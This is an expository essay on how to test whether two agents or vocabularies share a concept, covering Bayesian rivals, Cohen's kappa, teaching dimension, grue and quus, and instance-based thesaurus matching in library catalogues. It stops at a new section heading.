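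### Comparing the rivals

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often two agents disagree, but it doesn't give the probability that they have the same concept. To calculate that, an observer has to compare the hypothesis that they have the same concept with its rivals. In a Bayesian calculation, the observer gives each hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed agreements if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

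Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that A and B have the same concept. The other 0.5 is divided among three possibilities: B's concept differs from A's on 10% of instances (prior 0.3), on 0.1% of instances (0.1), or on no instances, because it is a different concept with the same extension (0.1). If neither agent makes mistakes, the probability that they agree on all 100 instances in the sample is 1 if their concepts are the same or have the same extension, about 0.905 if their concepts differ on 0.1% of instances, and about 0.00003 if they differ on 10%. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.5 for the same concept, 0.1 for a different concept with the same extension, 0.0905 for a 0.1% difference and 0.000008 for a 10% difference, which add up to about 0.69. The probability that A and B have the same concept is therefore 0.5 divided by 0.69, or about 0.72.

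| Agreements in a row | Same concept | Differs on 10% | Differs on 0.1% | Coextensive rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.72 | under 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | under 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.17 |

A hundred agreements eliminate the rival that differs on 10% of instances. The rival that differs on 0.1% becomes more probable at first, because it gains some of the probability that the first rival loses, and eliminating it takes thousands of agreements. No number of agreements can eliminate the coextensive rival, because it gives every agreement the same probability as sameness does. Sameness therefore stays five times as probable as the coextensive rival, and its probability can't rise above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

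That ceiling depends on the priors. If the coextensive rival had started at 0.01 and sameness at 0.59, the ceiling would have been about 0.98. It also depends on what "having the same concept" means. If having the same extension is enough, the coextensive rival counts as sameness, and the two probabilities should be added. Their sum is 0.87 after 100 agreements and approaches 1 with further agreement.

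Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for using informative priors when an event has not yet happened, even though neutral priors, or none, may seem more objective. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the new risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. Winkler and colleagues instead started from a prior with an average equal to the old risk and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. After they added the 167 patients, the average fell to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.11%. Several priors are supposed to be neutral, but they disagree badly when the event has not yet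 happened. After ten patients without a reaction, the upper limit could be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior.

Winkler and colleagues also show that using an upper limit as an estimate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results. If the false-positive rate was at the rule of three's upper limit, the probability that Casey had the disorder was 1.8%. If the rate was zero, as in the record so far, she certainly had it. Using the record and experts' opinions of the test, they estimated the probability at 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious limit made the disorder look less likely than it was.

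The same mistake is possible with two agents. After 100 agreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 3%, but with the priors in the table, the chance that the agents disagree about the next instance is only about 1 in 7,600. That figure is only as reliable as the priors, which gave no probability to a rival that differs on 1% of instances.

### Agreement by chance

When a term rarely applies, two agents can agree on most items even if their uses of the term are unrelated. Suppose each applies a term to 1% of items, chosen independently at random. Out of 10,000 items, they will on average both accept 1 and both reject 9,801, so they agree on 98.02%. On the other 198 items, one applies the term and the other doesn't.

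Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest value that the difference could have:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random agents, observed and chance agreement are both 0.9802, so kappa is 0. Suppose two other agents each apply the term to 100 of the 10,000 items, and 90 of these are the same. They agree on 99.8% of all items, only slightly more than the random agents' 98.02%, but their kappa is about 0.90. The Jaccard overlap, which is the share of items accepted by at least one agent that both accept, also shows the difference. It is 90 out of 110 for these agents but only 1 out of 199 for the random ones.

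Two agents can agree on every item in a sample by chance. If each picks 1% of items at random, they will agree on all of the first 100 about 13.5% of the time, nearly always because neither has applied the term to anything. Kappa is then undefined (zero divided by zero), and the sample contains no evidence about what either agent would accept. An upper limit on the disagreement rate can be just as uninformative. If a competent agent applies the term to 1% of items, an agent that never applies it will disagree on only that 1%.

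A better method is to sample separately from the items each agent accepts. If B accepts all 300 items drawn at random from those A accepts, then at 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the things under A's term fall outside B's. That supports mapping A's term as either equivalent to B's or narrower. Deciding which requires a second sample, drawn from the items B accepts.

None of this helps A and B in the park, where they never disagree by day and their kappa is a perfect 1.

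### Choosing the instances

Asking A and B about one bat would show that their terms differ, which asking about a thousand more pigeons would not do. An observer who can choose the instances should therefore look for ones on which the remaining candidate concepts differ.

Computer scientists use the term "version space" for the set of candidates that fit every verdict so far. To see how it shrinks, suppose an agent's rule depends only on whether an animal has feathers, flies, is nocturnal and weighs more than a kilogram. The rule may require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules, including "has feathers" and "flies and is not nocturnal".

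If the agent accepts a pigeon, the only rules left are the 16 that don't forbid feathers or flight and don't require night-time activity or a weight over a kilogram. If it then rejects a squirrel, that eliminates the four rules that mention neither feathers nor flight. The remaining 12 include A's rule, B's rule and "has feathers and flies". All 12 accept every pigeon and sparrow in the park and reject every dog and squirrel, so testing more of the park's daytime animals won't eliminate any of them.

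Three well-chosen animals make a much better test. A sparrow and a brown kiwi both have feathers, but the sparrow is light and flies by day, while the kiwi is heavy, flightless and active at night. If an agent accepts both, its rule either requires feathers and nothing else, or accepts every animal. If the agent also rejects a Samoan fruit bat, which is light and flies by day but has no feathers, its rule must be the one that requires feathers. B would fail this test because it would reject the kiwi.

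The labelled sparrow, kiwi and bat form a teaching set for "has feathers". *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) defines a teaching set for a hypothesis as a set of labelled examples that reduces the version space to that hypothesis alone. The hypothesis's teaching dimension is the size of its smallest teaching set, or infinity if it has none.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out the size of the smallest teaching set for several kinds of rule. For a rule of the kind above that mentions *r* out of *n* features, it is *r* + 2 examples or *n* + 1, whichever is fewer. Other rules accept whatever falls inside a box, such as fruit within a certain range of widths and a certain range of weights. These take at most 2 + 2*d* examples, where *d* is the number of measurements, so six are enough for the fruit. Two examples at opposite corners of the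 box show that it is at least that big, and one just outside each side shows that it is no bigger.

A teaching set for A's concept also works as a test of B. If B gives A's verdict on every example, and B's concept is one of the candidates, then B's concept is the same as A's. If B's concept is different, finding out which one it is can take more questions. Suppose A and B each call an animal "heavy" if it weighs at least a certain whole number of grams, and A's threshold is 500. A can check whether B's threshold is the same by asking about animals of 499 and 500 grams, because only a threshold of 500 would lead B to reject the first and accept the second. If B's threshold is different, A can find it by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) gives the error after *n* examples as about 1/2ⁿ when they are actively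 chosen, as in this search, and about 1/*n* when they are random. After ten examples, the error is about a thousandth with active choice and about a tenth with random examples.

### More rivals, more questions

Three animals were enough only because the observer had limited the candidate rules to 81. The table shows what happens with the same four features when the observer allows fewer or more rules.

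| Rules the agent might be using | Number of rules | Examples needed to single out "has feathers" |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four features by itself | 4 | 1 |
| Any list of required and forbidden features | 81 | 3 |
| Any rule that depends only on the four features | 65,536 | 16 |
| Any rule, including exceptions for individual animals | 2 to the power of the number of animals | Every animal |

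For the smallest class of rules, one large fruit bat is enough. It flies, is active at night and can weigh over a kilogram, but it has no feathers, so an agent that rejects it must be going by feathers. If the rule can be any function of the four features, each of the 16 combinations needs its own example, because an agent's verdict on one combination is no evidence of its verdict on another.

The test may require checking every instance even when the number of rivals isn't large. Suppose A accepts every pigeon, and B either does the same or accepts every pigeon except one. Then there is one rival for each pigeon, and asking about a pigeon eliminates only the rival that excludes it. Goldman and Kearns use a class with this structure to show that a teaching set may have to include every instance. They also prove that removing one concept from such a class, here "every pigeon", makes all the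 others easy to teach. If B makes an exception, the excluded pigeon is enough to identify B's concept, but showing that B makes no exception requires asking about every pigeon.

Showing that A and B nearly agree is much easier. According to *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018), the number of random examples needed to approximately learn a concept grows in proportion to the VC dimension of the set of candidates. This is the largest number of instances on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of verdicts. The pigeon rules have a VC dimension of only 1, because none of them rejects two pigeons. Among a thousand pigeons, two such rules differ on at most two, so an observer who picks the wrong rule will hardly ever misjudge a pigeon drawn at random.

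On a continuous scale, no finite number of test animals can show that A and B have exactly the same threshold. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes an infinite class with a VC dimension of 1 in which no concept has a finite teaching set. The possible thresholds for "heavy" form such a class if "heavy" can begin at any weight, not just at a whole number of grams. However close in weight A's two test animals are, B's threshold could be anywhere between them.

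When the class is finite, the observer still has to find a good set of instances. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest one is as hard as set covering, the problem of covering a collection of objects with as few sets as possible. Here the objects are the rivals, and each instance covers the rivals it would eliminate. No known fast method always finds the smallest set. But repeatedly choosing the instance that eliminates the most remaining rivals is fast, and the resulting set is larger than the smallest by at most a logarithmic factor.

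A more serious danger is that the agent's real rule isn't among the candidates. Suppose B accepts any animal that has feathers or weighs more than a kilogram. B will accept the sparrow and the kiwi and reject the Samoan fruit bat, so the three-animal test will wrongly identify B's rule as "has feathers". A large dog would expose the mistake, but the test doesn't include one. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) describes Hegedüs's extension of the teaching dimension to concepts outside the class. The examples then only have to leave at most one candidate. If they leave none, the observer learns that the class was too small, but if they leave one, it may still be wrong. The same risk affects keystone sets, short lists of questions meant to show whether someone understands a concept, because they can be short only if there are few ways to misunderstand the concept.

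### Grue

Some rival concepts fit every instance examined so far, no matter how carefully the observer chose those instances. The best known is Nelson Goodman's "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before a future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But an emerald first examined after *t* is grue only if it is blue, so the two words lead to different predictions about its color.

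Suppose that A's word means "green" and B's means "grue". Until *t*, they will agree about every gem that anyone shows them. B doesn't expect anything to change colour at *t*, and will go on applying the word to the old green emeralds afterwards. They will first disagree when they see a new green emerald, which A will accept and B will reject. So, unlike with a coextensive rival, some instances would distinguish the two concepts, but none is available yet. Applying the rule of three here would mean drawing a conclusion about the future from a sample taken entirely from the past.

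Carnap's method of asking about described cases might help. The observer could ask B whether the word would apply to a green emerald that nobody digs up until after *t*. This works if B can answer and the observer has guessed the right date. But there are infinitely many words like "grue", each with its own value of *t*, and a question about one date doesn't rule out the words with later dates.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" because its definition mentions a time, since whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things that are examined before *t* and to green things that are not. Someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" can then define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker the definition of "green" mentions a time.

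Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or words with the same extension, in many more predictions, successful or not. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched words wins. Kahane argues in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that this doesn't solve the riddle. The solution is also hard to apply to what another agent means, because entrenchment depends on the agent's community. If "green" is entrenched among English speakers, that is a reason to think that another English speaker means green. But if B comes from a community that has always made its predictions with "grue", that community's record is the relevant one, and it favours "grue".

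Others prefer "green" because it is simpler, or because it picks out a more natural property. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks 2006) includes unnaturalness among the possible faults of "grue". Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things don't, since a green emerald from before *t* and a blue sapphire from after it are both grue but differ in colour. The appeal to simplicity has the same weakness as the complaint about time, because the length of a definition depends on the language. The appeal to naturalness avoids this weakness if the resemblance is a real feature of the gems.

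All three replies can be read as reasons to give a low prior to the hypothesis that B means "grue". None of them points to a verdict B has already given that "grue" can't explain. If an observer thinks "green" is 999 times as probable as "grue" before seeing any emeralds, that ratio will be the same after a million emeralds, provided that *t* hasn't arrived. Continued agreement does rule out rivals whose dates have passed. Suppose the observer gives 0.9 to "green" and a total of 0.1 to rivals whose dates are spread evenly over the next ten years. After five years of agreement about newly found emeralds, half of those rivals have failed and the probability of "green" has risen to about 0.95.

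Knowing how the agent works can give us a good prior. To use "grue", B has to keep track of when someone first examined each gem. If B is a machine with a colour sensor but no clock and no access to such records, it can't be applying "grue", whatever words its designers would use to describe it. If it does have a clock, the low prior needs other support. Goodman's symmetry doesn't undermine this kind of evidence, because a machine without a clock still lacks one when we describe it using "grue" and "bleen".

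### Quus

Saul Kripke described a similar rival for arithmetic in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that a speaker has never added numbers as large as 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives his definition of a function called quaddition, or "quus" for short, which the speaker might have meant by "plus" all along:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

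Every sum the speaker has ever done fits both addition and quaddition. Asked for 68 + 57, someone who means plus should answer 125, and someone who means quus should answer 5. An observer can easily rule out quus by asking that question. Someone can then propose a new rival with a limit larger than 57, and a further question will rule that one out too.

Kripke ruled out this solution with another function, skaddition. It gives the ordinary sum if the numbers are small enough for the speaker to have any disposition to add them in a lifetime, and 5 otherwise. No answer the speaker will ever give, or is disposed to give, can distinguish skaddition from addition. For an observer who has only the speaker's answers, its probability relative to addition therefore never changes, as with the coextensive rival in the Bayesian calculation.

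A low prior for skaddition seems reasonable, because a child who learns to carry digits has learned a procedure that works the same way for numbers of any length, and skaddition needs an extra step that nobody taught. But Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the speaker *makes* the word mean plus, not how an observer could know which function the speaker means. The sceptic grants perfect memory and perfect knowledge of everything the speaker has done and thought. Pointing to the carrying procedure doesn't satisfy the sceptic, who will ask what makes it that procedure instead of one that changes for very long numbers. Kripke also has the sceptic reject the reply that plus is the simplest hypothesis. Simplicity can help in choosing between hypotheses about what someone means, but only if there is already a fact about what they mean.

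In the solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, members of a community may say that a newcomer means plus if the newcomer's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. The agreement itself entitles them to say this; it isn't evidence of some further fact in the newcomer's mind that fixes the right answer to every future sum. That may be a good account of how people talk about meaning, but someone who needs the newcomer to add up a long bill still has to decide how many cases are enough. If the bill includes larger numbers than the newcomer has been tested on, they also need a reason to expect the newcomer to keep adding in the same way.

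## How is a mapping tested on objects that both agents have labelled?

Comparing one of A's terms with one of B's is simple enough once somebody has decided which two to compare. But agents whose vocabularies developed separately may have thousands of terms each. An observer can test a proposed mapping between the two vocabularies on objects that both agents have labelled.

Let *f* be a mapping that gives each of A's terms a supposedly equivalent term of B's. The mapping passes if this holds for every term *t* of A's and every shared instance *x*:

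A applies *t* to *x* exactly when B applies *f*(*t*) to *x*

A single discriminating instance is enough to make the mapping fail, as the first bat does in the park.

This test is a special case of an idea from the theory of information flow, which Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman published in 1997. They describe anything that sorts things as a classification, which consists of a set of types (here, terms), a set of tokens (here, instances) and a record of which tokens fall under which types. An infomorphism from A's classification to B's is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions. The function *f* takes each of A's terms to one of B's terms, and the function *g* takes each of B's instances to one of A's instances. The two must fit together, so that for every term *t* of A's and every instance *b* of B's:

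A applies *t* to *g*(*b*) exactly when B applies *f*(*t*) to *b*

If both agents have judged the same objects, *g* can take each object to itself, and the condition turns into the test above.

### Rivers and streams

In *A Channel-Theoretic Foundation for Ontology Coordination*, Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou apply the theory to agents that can't inspect each other's ontologies and have to learn about them by exchanging instances. Their example, from the computer scientist John Sowa, is that English distinguishes a river from a stream by size, while French distinguishes a *fleuve*, which flows into the sea, from a *rivière*, which flows into another river.

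Suppose the English-speaking agent knows the Mississippi, the Ohio and the Captina, and the French-speaking agent knows the Rhône, the Saône and the Roubion. They share no instances, but someone could pair the Mississippi with the Rhône because both are large and reach the sea, and pair the others in the same way. Whoever chose the pairs would already have to understand both vocabularies, and Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou admit that it isn't clear where the agents would get this understanding. Their method therefore has the agents tell each other how they classify the same rivers, which requires only that each agent can classify a river that is new to it.

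If both agents judge the three American rivers, they get these results:

| | river | stream | *fleuve* | *rivière* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ohio | yes | no | no | yes |
| Captina | no | yes | no | yes |

No French term passes the test as an equivalent of "river", because *fleuve* fails on the Ohio and *rivière* fails on the other two objects. But the table supports some weaker claims. Every *fleuve* is a river, every stream is a *rivière*, nothing is both a *fleuve* and a stream, and everything is either a river or a *rivière*.

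These claims depend heavily on the choice of rivers. Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer point out in *IF-Map* that the result depended crucially on having no instance of a small stream that flows into the sea. The Veules in Normandy is such a stream. It reaches the English Channel after little more than a kilometre, and the French call it a *fleuve*. If the English-speaking agent calls it a stream because of its size, the Veules is a counterexample to all four claims.

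Having very few instances causes similar trouble. In Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou's example, the agents begin with the Ohio and the Roubion, and the French speaker calls both *rivières*. At that stage, the formal theory of what the agents have learned includes the statement that everything is a *rivière*. To be sure of reaching the right theory, the agents would have to exchange every instance, and Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou expect that the agents will usually stop well short of that.

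### Reading a two-by-two table

When people label thousands of objects, they make mistakes, so a mapping that is basically right will often fail the strict test. Programs that match vocabularies therefore count how often two terms go together. Suppose A and B have both labelled 1,000 objects, with these results for one term of A's and one of B's:

| | B applies its term | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
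| A applies its term | 80 | 20 |
| A doesn't | 0 | 900 |

The agents agree on 98% of the 1,000 objects, but mostly because neither term applies to 900 of them. The Jaccard overlap excludes those 900. Of the 100 objects that fall under at least one term, 80 fall under both, so the overlap is 0.8.

An overlap of 0.8 doesn't show how the terms are related. It would be the same if the 20 objects that fall only under A's term fell only under B's instead, or if ten fell under each term alone. To find the relation, the observer has to calculate what proportion of the objects under each term also fall under the other. Here, 80 of the 100 objects under A's term also fall under B's, and all 80 objects under B's term also fall under A's, so B's term is narrower than A's on this sample. If the 80 are a random sample of what B's term applies to, the observer can be 95% confident that less than 4% of the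 things under B's term fall outside A's.

If a few objects had fallen under B's term alone, the observer would have had to decide whether they were mistakes. That depends on how often the labellers make mistakes, and on whether a missing label means the labeller judged that the term doesn't apply. In the park it did, because A looked at each dog and rejected it. But a librarian who leaves a subject heading off a book may think the heading doesn't apply, or may have thought two headings were enough. The table counts both cases as "doesn't".

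### One shared book and a hundred

Suppose a library has two sets of subject headings, and a heading from one set and a heading from the other each appear on only one book, which is the same book. The Jaccard overlap of these two headings is 1. It would also be 1 if both appeared on the same hundred books and no others, although that would be much better evidence that they correspond.

Isaac, van der Meij and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Instance-Based Ontology Matching*, corrected for this by lowering the score when there are few shared books. If *s* is the number of books with both headings and *u* is the number with at least one, their formula is:

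corrected Jaccard = √(*s* × (*s* − 0.8)) / *u*

For the single book, this gives √0.2, or about 0.45. For the hundred books, it gives √(100 × 99.2) / 100, or about 0.996. Isaac and colleagues call their choice of 0.8 "relatively arbitrary". They say it makes one shared book count as much as a 20% overlap between headings with many books. But the formula makes it count as much as a 45% overlap, because 0.2 is the value before the square root.

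The next table compares the correction with the statistics of an unbroken run of agreements. It assumes that the two headings have always appeared together and that the books are a random sample of those that would get the first heading. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such books that would not get the second heading.

| Books with both headings | Jaccard | Corrected Jaccard | Upper limit on mismatch |
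|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.77 | 78% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.96 | 26% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.996 | 3% |

The correction is mild. With ten shared books, the score is 0.96, even though the second heading might be missing from a quarter of the books that get the first. This does little harm if the score is used only to rank candidate mappings, as Isaac and colleagues used it, but the score is not the probability that a mapping is correct.

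### Two thesauri in one library

The National Library of the Netherlands provided an unusually good test case. It keeps one collection of about a million items, covering all Dutch printed publications, and another of about 1.4 million books, mainly on the history, language and culture of the Netherlands. Librarians index the first with a thesaurus called Brinkman, which has 5,221 concepts, and the second with one called GTT, which has 35,194. That makes about 184 million possible pairs of concepts, one from each thesaurus. About 250,000 books are in both collections, and librarians had indexed these by hand with both thesauri.

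Isaac and colleagues used 243,886 of these doubly labelled books to rank pairs of headings by five measures. Two were the plain and corrected Jaccard measures. The others came from statistics and information theory:

- Pointwise mutual information compares how often two headings appear together with how often they would do so by chance.
- The log-likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is that they don't appear together merely by chance.
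- Information gain measures how much knowing one heading reduces uncertainty about the other.

The choice of measure made a large difference to which pairs ranked highest. The two Jaccard measures had 80% of their top 10,000 pairs in common, but plain Jaccard and the log-likelihood ratio shared only 39%, and information gain shared at most 15% with any other measure.

To check the rankings, the researchers sampled pairs from each list, taking more from the top than from further down. They counted identically worded pairs as correct without checking them. Three native Dutch speakers, who could look at the books concerned, judged the remaining 1,600 pairs as equivalent, broader, narrower, related or unlinked. The corrected Jaccard measure did best, with over 90% of its first 1,000 pairs correct. To estimate what share of the true equivalents each list included, the researchers counted how many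 of the 2,895 identically worded pairs were in it. At the point where a list had included about 70% of those, over 70% of its pairs so far were still correct.

These results are good, though they depend partly on the assumption about identical wording. Isaac and colleagues also report that experts still disagreed about some of the human judgements.

The simple Jaccard measures beat the more sophisticated ones partly because the main comparison counted only equivalent headings as correct. The researchers found that the corrected Jaccard was better at finding equivalent headings, while the log-likelihood ratio was better at finding related ones. When they also accepted broader, narrower and related headings, the log-likelihood ratio did slightly better.

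The log-likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence that two headings are connected at all, while the Jaccard measure comes closer to showing whether they are equivalent. Suppose two headings each appear on 1,000 of the 243,886 books and share 500 of them. Chance alone would give them about four books in common, so they are almost certainly connected, and their log-likelihood ratio is about 4,400. Now suppose two other headings appear on the same 20 books and no others. Their log-likelihood ratio is only about 400, because there are fewer books to provide evidence, but their Jaccard overlap is 1, compared with 0.33 for the more common headings.

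Pointwise mutual information has the opposite weakness, since it favours rare headings. Two headings that share their only book score about 17.9, while two with the same hundred books score about 11.3. Ignoring headings with fewer than ten books could reduce this problem. For the plain Jaccard measure, this improved precision but also threw away many correct pairs.

They also tried counting a book under every heading broader than its own, so that a book about dachshunds would also count as a book about dogs. This rarely helped, and it made the log-likelihood ratio much worse at finding equivalents. The thesauri weren't well suited to it, because nearly 20,000 of the GTT headings had no broader heading, and some of the links ran from a whole to its part, such as from the Bible to the Gospel of Luke.

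### Where the shared books mislead

Many headings appear on too few shared books to be tested. *Evaluating Thesaurus Alignments for Semantic Interoperability in the Library Domain* (Isaac, Wang and colleagues, 2009) reports that 11,134 of the GTT headings appear on none of the doubly labelled books. If neither of two headings appears on any shared book, the mapping between them passes the strict test whatever they mean, because there are no books on which they could disagree. About 230 Brinkman headings are also missing from the shared books, so roughly 2.5 million pairs would pass in this way. The Jaccard measure gives no score for such a pair, since it would have to divide zero by zero.

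Headings with only one or two books are more misleading, because they still get a score. Suppose one librarian gave a book a rare GTT heading for the place it describes, and another gave it a rare Brinkman heading for its topic. If neither heading was used for any other book, the two match perfectly despite their different meanings. With millions of pairs to choose from, some will match by luck, so an observer who picks the best match on one set of books needs a different set to test how good it is.

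Adding more books of the same sort doesn't prevent another type of error. In the doubly labelled collection, GTT's heading "excavations" and Brinkman's heading "Archaeology; the Netherlands" cover almost the same books. They don't mean the same thing, since a book about excavations in Egypt would fit only the first. But the collection is largely about the Netherlands, so it contains few books that fit only one of the headings, which is the same problem as with the park by day.

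Whether the difference between the headings matters depends on the purpose. A reader who wants the Dutch archaeology books will find them under either heading. But someone who merged the two thesauri and treated the headings as equivalent would file every book on Egyptian excavations under the Netherlands. Isaac and colleagues conclude that mappings based on overlap suit searching and re-indexing, while merging needs mappings based on meaning. They question whether a single equivalence relation can serve both purposes.

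Differences in how librarians work also weaken the evidence. A book has on average 2.3 headings from GTT and 1.65 from Brinkman. Both thesauri contain the word *diergedrag*, "animal behaviour", but Isaac and colleagues give an example of a book about cats that was assigned this heading from GTT and not from Brinkman. Some books have identical GTT headings but different Brinkman ones, so no rule for translating GTT headings into Brinkman headings could get all of them right.

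The researchers measured how much of the apparent error comes from such choices. They used mappings from Falcon, a program that works mainly from the wording of headings, to predict books' Brinkman headings from their GTT headings. Of the predicted headings, 53% matched ones the books already had. Four professional indexers then reviewed the predictions for 96 books and judged 75% of them correct, which suggests that many of the "wrong" headings were ones a librarian could reasonably have chosen.

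The indexers didn't always agree with one another either. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, they scored 0.62 on which headings were acceptable and 0.59 on which they would have chosen. So even a perfect mapping wouldn't reproduce a librarian's headings exactly, because another librarian using the same thesaurus wouldn't either.

### When few objects have two labels

Most pairs of vocabularies have no collection that is labelled with both. Schopman, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Instance-Based Ontology Matching by Instance Enrichment*, found a way to create double labels. For each book in one library, their program finds the most similar book in the other library and adds that book's headings to the first. For example, if a German book has the heading "Dachshunds" and the most similar French book has the heading "Teckel", the German book gets both. Once every book has two sets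 of headings, the program ranks pairs of headings by the corrected Jaccard measure.

The researchers tried this on the catalogues of the British and French national libraries, which describe about 2.5 million and 1.5 million books. The program didn't have the text of the books, so it compared the words in their catalogue records, such as titles, authors and sometimes abstracts, after translating them with Google Translate. It gave rare words more weight than common ones. Overall, the results were no better when the program copied headings from several similar books instead of one, or when it copied none if the best match was poor.

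Some of the copied headings will be wrong because the paired books are only similar. If the errors are scattered, correct pairs of headings will still occur more often than incorrect ones. The method is less reliable if the errors are systematic. For example, if the French library had no books on dachshunds, the program might pair all the British library's dachshund books with general books about dogs, and "Dachshunds" would seem to match a heading for dogs.

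Schopman and colleagues checked the program's mappings against 57,650 that experts had made by hand. About 70% of the 1,000 highest-ranked mappings were correct by this standard. Of the 100,000 highest-ranked, only about 25% were correct, but these included about 55% of the experts' mappings.

They also used a re-indexing test, which doesn't require experts to judge the mappings. The two libraries had 182,460 books in common, which the researchers identified by ISBN and left out when they created the mappings. They then used the mappings to translate each book's British headings into French ones, and its French headings into British ones, and compared the results with the headings librarians had given the book.

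Suppose a mapping translates "Dogs" as "Chiens" and "Cats" as "Chats". If a book's British headings are "Dogs" and "Cats", the predicted French headings are "Chiens" and "Chats". If its actual French headings are "Chiens" and "Allergie", half of the predicted headings are correct (the precision), and the prediction includes half of the actual ones (the recall). The test averages these figures over the books.

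Because the books played no part in creating the mappings, a good result can't be due to choosing pairs of headings that happened to fit those books. The test gives more weight to common headings, since a mistake about a heading counts once for every book that has it. This helps estimate how often the mapping will fail in use, but it gives little information about rare headings. The books that both national libraries own may also not be typical of either collection.

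The two tests gave very different results for a rival program that matched headings by their wording. After translation, its mappings covered 86% of those the experts had made. But on the re-indexing test, the program based on similar books had better precision. Schopman and colleagues suggest that the experts may have relied on dictionaries and their own translations, so their list favoured headings with similar wording. If so, agreement with the experts partly measured whether a program worked the way they did. The two programs had at most 17% of their mappings in common, which suggests that each could find correspondences the other missed.

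The researchers also created mappings from the books that both libraries held. Near the top of the ranking, these were better than the mappings from similar books, but further down the two methods were about equally good.

An ISBN makes it easy to tell that two records describe the same book. Without such an identifier, agents must first find the instances they share. Roos and Wiesman (2006), in *Handling interoperability by learning ontology mappings*, describe a way to do this. One agent's address book might give a man's street as "Castle Lane 1", while the other's stores the street and house number separately. The first agent sends its whole record as a list of words, and the second looks for a record that contains many of the same words. It uses the shared words to estimate the probability that both records describe the same person. The agents work out which fields correspond only after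 they have found enough pairs of matching records. The method assumes that some people appear in both address books, and that each concept in one corresponds to a single concept in the other.

### Agents that exchange examples

Agents that can classify new objects don't need to start with objects that both have already labelled, because each can label the other's examples. Williams built a system of such agents, called DOGGIE, in *Learning to Share Meaning in a Multi-Agent System*. Each agent starts with web pages sorted into categories, like a person's bookmark folders, and learns rules for recognising each category from the words on its pages.

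An agent tests whether another agent shares a concept by sending it the concept's name and some example pages. The second agent applies its own rules to find what proportion of the pages fall under one of its concepts. It compares this proportion with how often its rules for that concept were right on the pages it learned from. Suppose the rules were right 80% of the time and the first agent sent ten pages. If eight or more fall under the concept, the second agent replies that it knows the concept. If two or fewer do, it replies that it doesn't, and anything in between counts as "may know".

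If the second agent knows or may know the concept, it sends back some of its own pages. If it answered "know", the first agent checks these pages with its own rules. This second step matters because the second agent's concept could be much broader and still cover all the first agent's pages. If the first agent's concept is dogs and the second's is pets, the second agent will accept every page about dogs, but the first will reject the pages about cats it receives. The two steps estimate the same two proportions as the two-by-two table, without either agent having to judge a large common collection.

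Williams tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents on categories from Magellan, an early web directory, with ten example pages for each concept. The test pages were different from those the agents had learned from. The results were poor, with precision of 3.5% and recall of about 17% for 16 agents. Precision here meant the share of retrieved concepts that got the answer "know", and recall was the share of all matching concepts in the group that the agents found.

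Williams attributes this partly to the small number of examples and partly to the agents initially asking others who didn't have the concept. In a second round, the agents contacted only those who had already passed the test, and precision rose to 100%. But an answer of "know" counted as a success, so this figure shows that the agents remembered their earlier matches without showing whether an outside judge would have accepted them.

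The rules the agents learned were another weakness. One rule put a page in the category for pet dogs if it contained the word "because" and did not contain the word "danny". A great many rules fit ten examples, and most of them have nothing to do with dogs. This one may have fitted the pages the agent had seen, but it was unlikely to work on another agent's pages about dogs.

The agents also tended to rely on different words for the same subject. Williams therefore added a procedure for pages that lacked a word a rule required. The agent would look for other words that usually accompanied the missing one and accept them in its place. With 16 agents, this raised recall to about 35% and precision to about 7%, a clear improvement, but the agents still missed most of the matching concepts. Other systems let agents revise their categories when they disagree, instead of only reporting the mismatch.

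### Matching without instances

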